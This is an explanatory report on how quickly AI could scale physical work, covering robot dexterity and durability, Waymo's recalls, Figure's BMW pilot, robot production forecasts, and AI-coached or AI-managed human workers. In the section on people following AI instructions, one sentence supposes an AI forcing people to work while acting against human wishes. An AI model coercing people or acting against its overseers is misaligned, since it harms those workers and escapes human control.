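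Robot hands are also weak. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while Inference Magazine cites limits of nine kilograms for NASA's Robonaut 2 and four for the Shadow hand, an advanced five-fingered model. Industrial arms lift much more with simpler grippers, so the difficulty is combining strength and finesse in one hand. Brooks writes that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Factories use two-fingered grippers and suction cups instead, and shippers have adopted softer packaging that suction cups can grab easily.

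Binder's example of amputees who use hooks suggests that much work doesn't require dexterous hands. Lee, who is far more sceptical than Cotra about fast automation, also thinks that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. This would work well in a new factory, but in an old power station people would have to replace the existing knobs before the robots could use them.

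Lee worries more about endurance. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its cuts. Better control could reduce wear by avoiding falls and jerky movements, but a worn gearbox would still need repair. How much this matters depends on the cost of repairs.

Scientific American reports wide disagreement among experts. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, said the gap would close in a few years. That September, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. Brooks also wrote a year before GPT-6 Astra. The rapid gains since then weaken his case that today's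 methods cannot teach robots to handle objects, but they do not affect his points about the strength and lifespan of robot fingers.

### What hardware research has to wait for

If robots do need better hands, AI would have to help develop them. Electric motors are a problem for fingers because they become much less effective as they get smaller, with more of their power turning into heat. The British research agency ARIA is funding alternatives, including a material with liquid droplets that squeezes together under an electric current, a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle but needs a very high voltage, and clutches that let several joints share a gearbox. Inference Magazine reviewed these projects and concluded that AI would help with all of them but would not finish any without physical trials.

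| Work | What AI could speed up | What needs physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Touch-sensitive skin | Finding materials and arranging the sensors | Whether the skin survives a month of heavy use |
| Artificial muscles | Predicting how a material will behave | Collecting the measurements on which the predictions depend |
| Joints with fewer gears | Finding magnet layouts that balance strength and weight | Whether the joint lasts and a factory can make it |
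| Training methods for robots | Inventing and programming them | Whether they work on a real robot |

Suppose developing a new robotic hand takes ten rounds, each with two weeks of design and six weeks of building and testing, or 80 weeks in all. An AI that designed instantly would cut this only to 60 weeks. If its simulations also reduced the ten rounds to three, the total would fall to 18 weeks. So the quality of the simulations matters more than the speed of thinking. Companies can also test many versions at once, although a month-long wear test still takes a month unless engineers find a shorter test that predicts the result.

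More spending could also improve robot hands. Cotra asks whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how. A better hand is worth little today because the software cannot make full use of it. Once AI could make full use of better hands, each improvement would let robots do more paid work, and companies would have reason to spend far more on developing them. Progress in control would then speed up hardware research even if AI designed none of the hardware.

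Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that over the past 50 years, robots have become able each year to do about 2% of the physical work they could not yet do. At that rate, halving the remainder takes about 34 years, so halving it in three or four would require progress about ten times as fast. The remainder includes most of nursing and general repair, where today's robots can do little even in highly controlled surroundings. But the estimate covers only what robots can do autonomously. Some of the remaining work is out of reach because robots are poorly controlled, and better AI could enable them to do it without new hardware.

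## From a working robot to millions in use

Even if better AI solves robot control and simple hands turn out to be good enough, somebody still has to build millions of robots, fit them into workplaces and keep them running. Delivery robots and driverless taxis are useful evidence of how long this takes, because both worked well years before they became common.

### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

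Around 2020, Timothy B. Lee went to George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's sidewalk robots, which are boxes on wheels that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote an article saying they seemed about to be everywhere. When he and Cotra talked six years later, Starship was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

Lee could not say exactly why. He doubted that Starship had needed any major breakthrough, at least in hardware. He suspected that the causes were the engineering work needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the cost of the people who maintain them, and thin margins. If he is right that the obstacles were repair and price, Starship is weak evidence about robots that do more valuable work, because customers won't pay much to have a sandwich delivered. An owner who saved $30 an hour by using a robot could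 afford a lot of maintenance.

The robotaxi company Waymo had a harder technical problem. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Lee recalls that about ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Waymo now has the largest driverless fleet in the United States. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, and those miles earn no fare.

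Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that the company would use some of the $5 billion it had just borrowed to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would mean doubling the fleet every six months. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. A recall in late November covered its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, so it will probably miss the 2026 target by a wide margin.

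Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a human body and 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. He supports this forecast with Waymo, which has taken 17 years to get to a few thousand cars. But most of that time went into making the cars reliable enough to carry strangers through traffic, where one error can kill. A robot that loads boxes can start work while it is much less reliable. Growth can also be fast once a machine is good enough. If Waymo could keep doubling its fleet every six months, it would have 100 million cars in about seven years, although few industries have grown that fast for that long.

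### When many cars meet the same surprise

In ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, the roboticist Ryan Julian, who says he has no inside information, says that a Waymo car that can't handle a situation pulls over at the nearest safe place and contacts a support centre. Someone there gives it high-level instructions, such as where to go next, but does not steer. He thinks this explains why the service can make money without being able to drive everywhere, since a little human help covers the situations that are hardest to automate.

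Sharing remote staff among many driverless cars depends on the cars needing help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a person to confirm this. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. A staffing calculation that assumes random, independent requests would have missed this problem.

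Roadworks have caused longer-lasting problems. Waymo recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Three cars then entered an active closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways effective November 11, 2026, and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department acted because earlier corrections had not stopped the incursions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo says the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

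Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo later recalled all 4,488 vehicles over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police officers' hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

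An older software fix is also in doubt. In 2025 Waymo changed its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses whose lights were flashing. On November 6, 2026, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the fix's installation, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

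Waymo's main obstacle is capability in rare situations, and regulation adds a delay after each failure. A robot fleet is more exposed to such delays than a human workforce because every machine runs the same software. After a handful of incidents, thousands of Waymo cars were off the freeways within days, whereas a city would not take every taxi driver off the freeway because one misread a police officer's signal. But shared software also means that a working fix reaches every car at once. Regulators have less reason to intervene inside a private factory, but an owner who found a dangerous fault in one humanoid would still want to stop all of them.

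### A humanoid at a BMW plant

Humanoids have a much shorter record. One of the best-documented jobs was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure AI tested its Figure 02 robot for 11 months. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. It had to place parts to within five millimetres in two seconds. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

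Figure set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. It published the targets but not the results. At three parts per cycle, its totals of 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours work out to 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds, which is far slower than the target. However, the robot may have spent part of that time waiting for the line, since 30,000 cycles would be exactly one for each car.

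The pilot was small. Figure's head, Brett Adcock, said in February 2025 that a "fleet" of its robots was already doing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until March a robot had only practised outside production hours, and that a single robot had since moved into live production to do the same limited task. The pilot ended with two robots, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of work for one robot.

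The forearm failed most often. It has to fit three directions of movement, wiring and electronics into a small space that gets hot. Figure redesigned the wrist of its next model, Figure 03, to remove a circuit board and the cables that moved with the joint. The difficulty of designing hands and wrists therefore led to repairs at BMW, even though the job required little dexterity.

BMW Group called the pilot a success and chose Figure 03 for a harder job in logistics. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes how the robot picks parts out of containers, puts them into slots in the order the assembly line needs them, and pulls the loaded cart. The parts may have shifted or may partly hide one another, so this is a step towards an unstructured environment. Speed is still the obstacle there. In August 2026, BMW's head of logistics in Spartanburg said that the robots were "still slower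 than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

Other carmakers are trying humanoids. Mercedes is testing them for sorting and handling components, and Tesla stopped making two car models at part of its California factory to free up space for its Optimus robot. But Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center warns that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", since simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs. Lee similarly says that a simple robot can often do 90% of a task if a person sets the box of parts down next to it.

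### Machines with one job

Humanoids therefore compete with specialised robots as well as with people. VerWey notes that Amazon alone reports operating a million robots, while humanoids rarely do better than people in warehouses.

Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers, is one of these specialized robots. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) puts the worldwide fleet's current pace at about 800,000 boxes a week. A person who unloaded 300 boxes an hour would move 12,000 in a 40-hour week, so the whole fleet does the work of about 70 people. The robot clearly can do the job, so the obstacles to wider use are more likely to be price, demand or the effort of installing it.

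Chinese factories are trying robots in a wider range of jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot from the sewing technology company Aitu that separates pieces of fabric, which slip and stretch. Aitu reports a success rate of 97% for one type of product and fabric. If the robot handled a piece every 20 seconds, it would fail about five times an hour. Aitu estimates that the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. That is a good investment for a factory that can't find enough staff, though the payback period is 13 times the six weeks in Binder's example.

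Robots do better with rigid parts. According to PIABOT Robotics, its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. The robot's true error rate in that job is therefore probably below about 0.13%. On another line, the G2 cut the time for tapping holes in seat-belt parts from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Robots of this kind can already be faster than a person in a fixed job with familiar parts.

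The obstacle is moving from one such job to the next. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says that humanoids perform individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. A robot that has learned to handle one fabric may struggle with another. Xinhua also lists heat, wear, and dust and reflections that disturb the cameras as problems. It adds that a lack of common interfaces and safety standards makes each installation more expensive. Lou expects companies to test robots in single processes from 2026 to 2028, and to begin using them across several coordinated tasks between 2028 and 2030.

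Better robot policies could greatly shorten this process. Julian recalls that each new application used to need a room full of specialists to write its software. He hopes that a business will soon be able to train a robot for a new job with a week to a month of data collection. If so, installation would hardly slow the spread of robots. But collecting the data is still slow. A training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi has 40 robots and expects to produce a little over 90 hours of useful training a day, or just over two hours per robot.

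Buyers may also adopt robots more slowly than the technology allows. VerWey notes that installations of new industrial robots fell worldwide between 2023 and 2024, even though manufacturers worried about labour shortages. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that humanoid shipments have roughly quadrupled in 2026, but mainly to laboratories and showrooms.

### What it costs to keep a robot running

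The purchase price is only part of what a robot costs. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) contrasts a common projection of $2 an hour with a public filing that implies about $51 an hour for a robot that works a single shift. One filing is thin evidence, but it shows how much the hourly cost depends on how many hours the robot works. At 2,000 hours a year, $51 an hour comes to about $100,000 a year. If most of that is a fixed cost, a robot that worked 6,000 hours a year would cost about $17 an hour, which is less than many workers earn.

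Repairs have a similar effect. Lee argues that a robot would not be economically viable if it went back to the factory every week because its elbow motor had worn out. To see when this is true, suppose that Binder's $30,000 robot, which replaces labour at $30 an hour, breaks down once a week. Each repair costs $900, made up of $500 for parts and eight hours of a technician's time at $50 an hour. The table ignores the working time lost during repairs.

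| Hours worked per week | Wages saved per week | Left after a weekly repair | Time to pay back $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | $5,040 | $4,140 | 7 weeks |
| 80 | $2,400 | $1,500 | 20 weeks |
| 40 | $1,200 | $300 | 100 weeks |

A robot that works around the clock can pay for itself even with this terrible record, but one that works a single shift would probably wear out first. Lee's argument is strongest for robots that are idle much of the time or work far from a repair shop. At a remote pumping station, the technician's journey could cost more than the repair.

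Weekly repairs would be a bigger problem for a large fleet than for a single owner. If each robot needed eight hours of repairs a week, a technician working 40 hours could maintain only five, so ten million robots would need two million technicians. If each robot needed only one eight-hour repair a year, 40,000 technicians would be enough. Robots could eventually do this work themselves. Until then, durability would limit how many robots an economy could keep in use, even if it could build more.

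### How many robots factories make now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed public estimate of how quickly production could grow. It first estimates how many robots of each kind factories made in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Main uses or buyers |
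|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security, surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Varied, with a recent surge in military use |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuuming floors |

The quadrupling of humanoid shipments in 2026 matches a doubling time of six months. But the trend starts from only a few hundred machines. If it continued to 2031, factories would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière call this extrapolation much more speculative than their others. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because customers already put those robots to work. Chinese manufacturers have cut the price of these robots to as little as $1,600, more than 90% below Boston Dynamics'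 prices.

A shortage of factory space is not limiting humanoid production today. Agility Robotics has a plant with a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but it makes only about 150 to 500, probably because too few customers have a use for them yet. Production limits would start to matter only after robots became much more capable.

### What happened when demand jumped before

Denain and Rivière estimate the effect of such an improvement from cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for complicated goods. They compare the yearly output multiplier before and after the shock. A multiplier of 2 means that output doubled in a year.

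| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

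In the cases considered most comparable, growth accelerated by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots now multiplies by about 2.3 each year. Acceleration by a factor of 2.2 would raise this to about 5, so output would double about every five months. Output of drones, robotic arms and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

Robots could take more or less time than the products in these cases. They could take more because governments ordered car factories to make weapons in the Second World War, and no government has done the same for robots. They could take less because a robot that could do most manual work would be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the table, so companies could spend much more to remove each obstacle. But money did not remove every delay during the war. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost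 nothing, despite huge government funding and the urgency of the war.

### Buildings and gears

Building new factories is the first delay. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China with unlimited money, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, an equivalent project takes two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months in the United States. Ford converted a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. The one-year conversion in *AI 2027* is therefore realistic for a single assembly plant, but the scenario is more ambitious because suppliers would have to expand at the same time.

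Building and running these factories would take few people. Denain and Rivière assume, based on Agility's plant, that a square foot of factory space can produce about 0.09 humanoids a year, close to the figure for cars. Making ten million humanoids a year would then require 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build them, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Most of these jobs need no advanced skills, so the staff could train during construction.

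Parts are a tighter limit. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The design that Denain and Rivière use needs six planetary reducers, for joints that carry a lot of weight, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal reducers a year. Even if all of them went to humanoids, the supply of either type would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times output in 2025.

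Other parts would run short later. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a strong push or pull, would be enough for 1.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the market. Financial analysts cited by VerWey think only roller screws and some torque and touch sensors cannot yet be mass-produced. This is compatible with a shortage of reducers, which industry already knows how to mass-produce but does not make in large enough numbers for millions of humanoids.

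Reducers should be easier to scale up than computer chips. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are already expanding production and accepting lower profits than their Japanese rivals. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and to quadruple by 2030, even without a jump in demand. If demand does jump, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible.

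Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if the whole industry adopted similar hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple. The same supply would then be enough for only a third as many robots. Forecasters therefore cannot easily assume both very dexterous hands and the fastest growth in production. Robots with wheels instead of legs would need fewer of the heavy planetary reducers, but the supply of cycloidal reducers would still limit production unless engineers also changed the arms.

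Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 goes into building factories, which leaves about two years of fast growth. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if the supply of reducers expands quickly. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably humanoids with simple hands. The wartime cases alone had suggested 10 to 30 million. For four-legged robots, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million a year.

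### How much work the robots could do

The number of human workers a robot fleet can replace depends on yearly production P, the robots' lifetime L in years, the hours H each robot works per year, and its speed s relative to a person. If production stays constant for long enough, the number of robots in use is P × L. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, the fleet replaces P × L × H × s ÷ 2,000 workers.

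A robot that lasts five years and matches human speed replaces three people if it works 6,000 hours a year, or about 16 hours a day. At 1,250 hours, the total for the BMW pilot, it replaces 0.6.

| Humanoids made per year | Humanoids in use | Workers replaced at 6,000 hours | Workers replaced at 1,250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2.5 million | 7.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 3 million | 15 million | 45 million | 9.4 million |
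| 10 million | 50 million | 150 million | 31 million |

Denain and Rivière write that billions of people do physical work. If the number is two billion, then making ten million robots a year, each working 6,000 hours a year for five years, would eventually replace only 7.5% of them. To replace them all, industry would have to make about 133 million robots a year, roughly one and a half times the number of motor vehicles it makes now. Lifetime matters as much as production. If robots lasted one year instead of five, ten million a year would replace 30 million workers rather than 150 million. Early robots may well be retired quickly even if they still work, because better ones become available. Figure, for example, retired all its Figure 02 robots when the next model came out.

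The fleet would also take years to build up. If production rose at a steady percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, about eight million humanoids would exist by then. Working 6,000 hours a year each, they could do the work of about 23 million people. That is just over 1% of the world's manual workers, but more than the entire US manufacturing workforce of about 13 million. If the owners put most of the robots to work making machines, power equipment and more robots, the effect on growth could be much larger than one would expect from their share of the world's manual labor.

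Denain and Rivière mostly leave out two things that could make production grow faster. The first is robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. Their staffing figures suggest that assembly would benefit least. About 50,000 robots, each working 6,000 hours a year, could replace all the people who build and run the factories for ten million humanoids. Robots would help more by making scarce parts and by keeping construction going overnight.

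The second omission is superintelligent management, since the estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run everything. A superintelligent AI could order machinery before a shortage appeared, find faults in a new production line sooner, and redesign robots around whichever part was scarcest. It would still have to wait for suppliers to make and install the machines that cut the gears. How much time it would save is unknown because the wartime cases involved only human managers.

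The long-run forecast depends most on whether growth continues after 2030. Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. From 10 million a year at the end of 2030, yearly doubling would bring production to 133 million in the second half of 2034. About 190 million humanoids would then exist, less than seven years after the jump in demand, whereas Lee expects this to take 10 to 20 years. He accepts that costs fall predictably once manufacturing starts to scale up, but he has doubts about repairs and the last few percent of reliability, where he sees no such trend. Four-legged robots and robotaxis could provide early evidence on both, because many already work for paying customers.

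## People acting on instructions from AI

While robots are scarce, AI could direct human workers, as in the first stage that Forethought describes. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman described an untrained worker who wears a smartphone on a headset and follows an AI coach. Billions of smartphones already exist, so this would need little new hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, said in 80,000 Hours' *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025) that he expects a company with superintelligent AI to pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. There, the AI would talk each unskilled builder, whom he calls a "moist robot", through every step.

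Having people carry out an AI's instructions avoids most of the problems that robots have in unstructured environments. A person has strong hands with a sense of touch, can climb a narrow staircase and can recover from a slip without help. An AI that takes several seconds to respond is too slow to keep a legged robot upright, but fast enough to tell a builder which beam to install next.

How much work AI could get done through people depends on why they follow its instructions. Employees who know they work for an AI-run business can learn a job over months and point out mistakes. Strangers an AI hires for a single errand may never learn what the errand is for. People an AI forces to work have good reason to go slowly or do damage. Forecasts of growth rely mainly on willing employees, while strangers and forced workers matter more for an AI acting against human wishes.

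### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Forethought gets its tenfold rise in physical output by multiplying three factors. The product is 12, which it rounds down.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | US labourers' pay ($13–26 an hour) and studies of differences between workers in the same firm |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Studies of differences between firms |
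| More manual workers | about 2 | No source |

The first factor is based on the assumption that AI could bring the average worker up to the level of the very best. In the two studies of mostly manual jobs that Forethought cites, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 or 1.9 times the average. Only about one worker in 740 is that good. To bring everyone to that level, AI guidance would have to make up for differences in strength, age and practice as well as in knowledge. Workers with AI guidance might even surpass today's best, since an AI could combine more methods than any one person knows.

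The studies of firms suggest that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. Some of that advantage probably comes from better machines, which advice cannot supply. Forethought partly allows for this by using two standard deviations for firms instead of three. Good firms probably also have better workers, in which case the estimate counts part of the gain twice.

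The third factor depends heavily on the country. If 30% of workers do manual jobs, doubling their number requires 43% of the other workers to change jobs. If 70% already do manual jobs, moving all the others would raise the number by only 43%. Shulman is more optimistic about rich countries, where he thinks the supply of manual labor could grow tenfold. He counts time spent on physical movement rather than job titles, and points out that even factory workers spend much of a shift looking at things and deciding what to do. An AI could take over much of the deciding, but workers also spend some of their time waiting for a machine to finish or for concrete to set.

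Using the lower figures from these studies, and assuming no one changes jobs, output would rise about 2.7 times. Using the higher figures and twice as many manual workers, it would rise about 14 times. Both results assume that the supply of machines, materials and energy keeps up. For example, a lorry driver with perfect coaching would still have only one lorry and have to obey the speed limit. Shulman similarly warns that his estimate of a five- to tenfold gain from raising workers everywhere to rich-country productivity ignores the time needed to build them new tools.

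Some machines have spare capacity. A factory that runs one 40-hour shift leaves its equipment idle for three-quarters of the week, so a second shift could double its output without new machines. Steelworks and power stations that already run day and night have much less spare capacity. When Forethought estimates how fast robots could multiply, it reduces the combined gain from better workers and organisations from sixfold to between twofold and fourfold, because new factories are hard to build quickly. That range is probably also a better guide than tenfold to the gains from AI-directed labour in its first few years.

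An industrial explosion would need even less than that to start. Novices coached by AI could fill many of the 80,000 to 160,000 jobs building and running plants that assemble ten million humanoids a year. They would help less with the gear shortage, because gear makers also need precision machine tools.

### Whether AI can make novices competent

AI guidance has so far helped untrained people much less in a laboratory than at a computer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly split 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught either group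 any laboratory work beyond safety rules.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6, which is compatible with both no benefit and a doubling.

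The trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI got further into the procedures, and they were more likely than those without it to complete each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

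Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The two studies used different people and different tasks, so the gap between 1.4 and 4.16 doesn't cleanly measure how much harder physical work is. Zhang also found that the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. The novices evidently didn't get the best out of the models, and an AI that gave the instructions itself might avoid some of that loss.

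The main weakness of the laboratory trial as evidence about AI-directed work is that participants had to notice a problem, describe it to a chatbot and judge the answer. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a photo. In Forethought's scheme, the AI watches continuously and can step in before a mistake spreads. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. It is therefore better evidence about using chatbots for reference than about working with a good AI coach.

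Live correction by AI should suit construction and assembly better than biology, because a crooked panel is visible on camera at once, while cells may die days after a mistake. But the AI has to recognise when a step is finished, which the models in *LADDER* often failed to do. A person wrongly told to redo good work could at least object, which most robots could not do.

### Practice, demonstration and touch

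Some manual skills come only with practice. A novice welder can understand every instruction and still move the torch unevenly. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. An AI coach could choose or generate a video of the exact step a worker is on, then correct the worker's movements as many times as needed. Hong and colleagues suggest augmented reality, which could show workers where to put their hands.

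Touch is harder to share. An AI watching through a headset cannot feel whether a screw has started to cross-thread, and a novice may not recognise the feeling or know how to describe it. Tools can help, such as a torque wrench that clicks at the right tightness, but many jobs have no such tool. An experienced repairer working by feel behind a pipe would still have a large advantage over a coached beginner.

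Having an AI divide a job into small steps would get around many of these limits, because each person would have to practise only one or two steps, as on an assembly line. This works for a thousand identical factory units, but it is much less useful in repair, where the next fault may be one that neither the worker nor the AI has seen.

### Shops with an AI manager

AI systems already manage a few people who do physical work. In April 2026 Andon Labs, which developed the Butter-Bench robot test, opened a shop in San Francisco under an AI manager named Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

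The AI manager could get people to do the physical work, but KTVU describes mistakes in the staff schedule and large, unnecessary orders. At the company's café in Stockholm, another AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the manager then suggested using a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

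In August, Luna became the first AI reported to have fired a person, an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna gave repeated warnings and recommended the dismissal, but that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. The shop still had human employees in December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) covered the aftermath.

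These are two small experiments by one company, and later models may well avoid such errors. Still, they give reason to doubt that today's AI could triple an average firm's productivity by managing it. They also show the value of willing staff, who supplied the physical common sense that the manager lacked, whereas someone merely obeying orders might have put the eggs in the oven.

### Hiring strangers for errands

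RentAHuman is the best-known market where AI agents can hire people. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in February 2026. Agents can post a task, choose a worker and pay through a software interface. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, detected that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

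Far more people have signed up to RentAHuman than it has work for. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries, but Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found only 303 public listings on February 20. The site's headline figure of about 12,000 matched the total number of workers those listings sought, since a single listing can seek many people, such as 500 social media followers. Almost none of these places had been filled. A reporter who worked on the site for two days that month earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

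Agents also posted fewer of the listings than the site's premise suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 listings to software channels, which people can use as well as AI. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that, by the end of May, only 72 of 779 listings had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and these labels used 20 different names. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Two rival sites were nearly empty.

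YeckehZaare found that 48.5% of the listings required physical action, whereas in February only about 8% had been closed to remote workers. This difference does not show a rise in physical work, because YeckehZaare's study relied on people reading each listing in full, while the February figure came from the site's own remote-work setting. The company's Y Combinator profile lists an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics firms among its live uses. The data collection may help to replace the people doing it.

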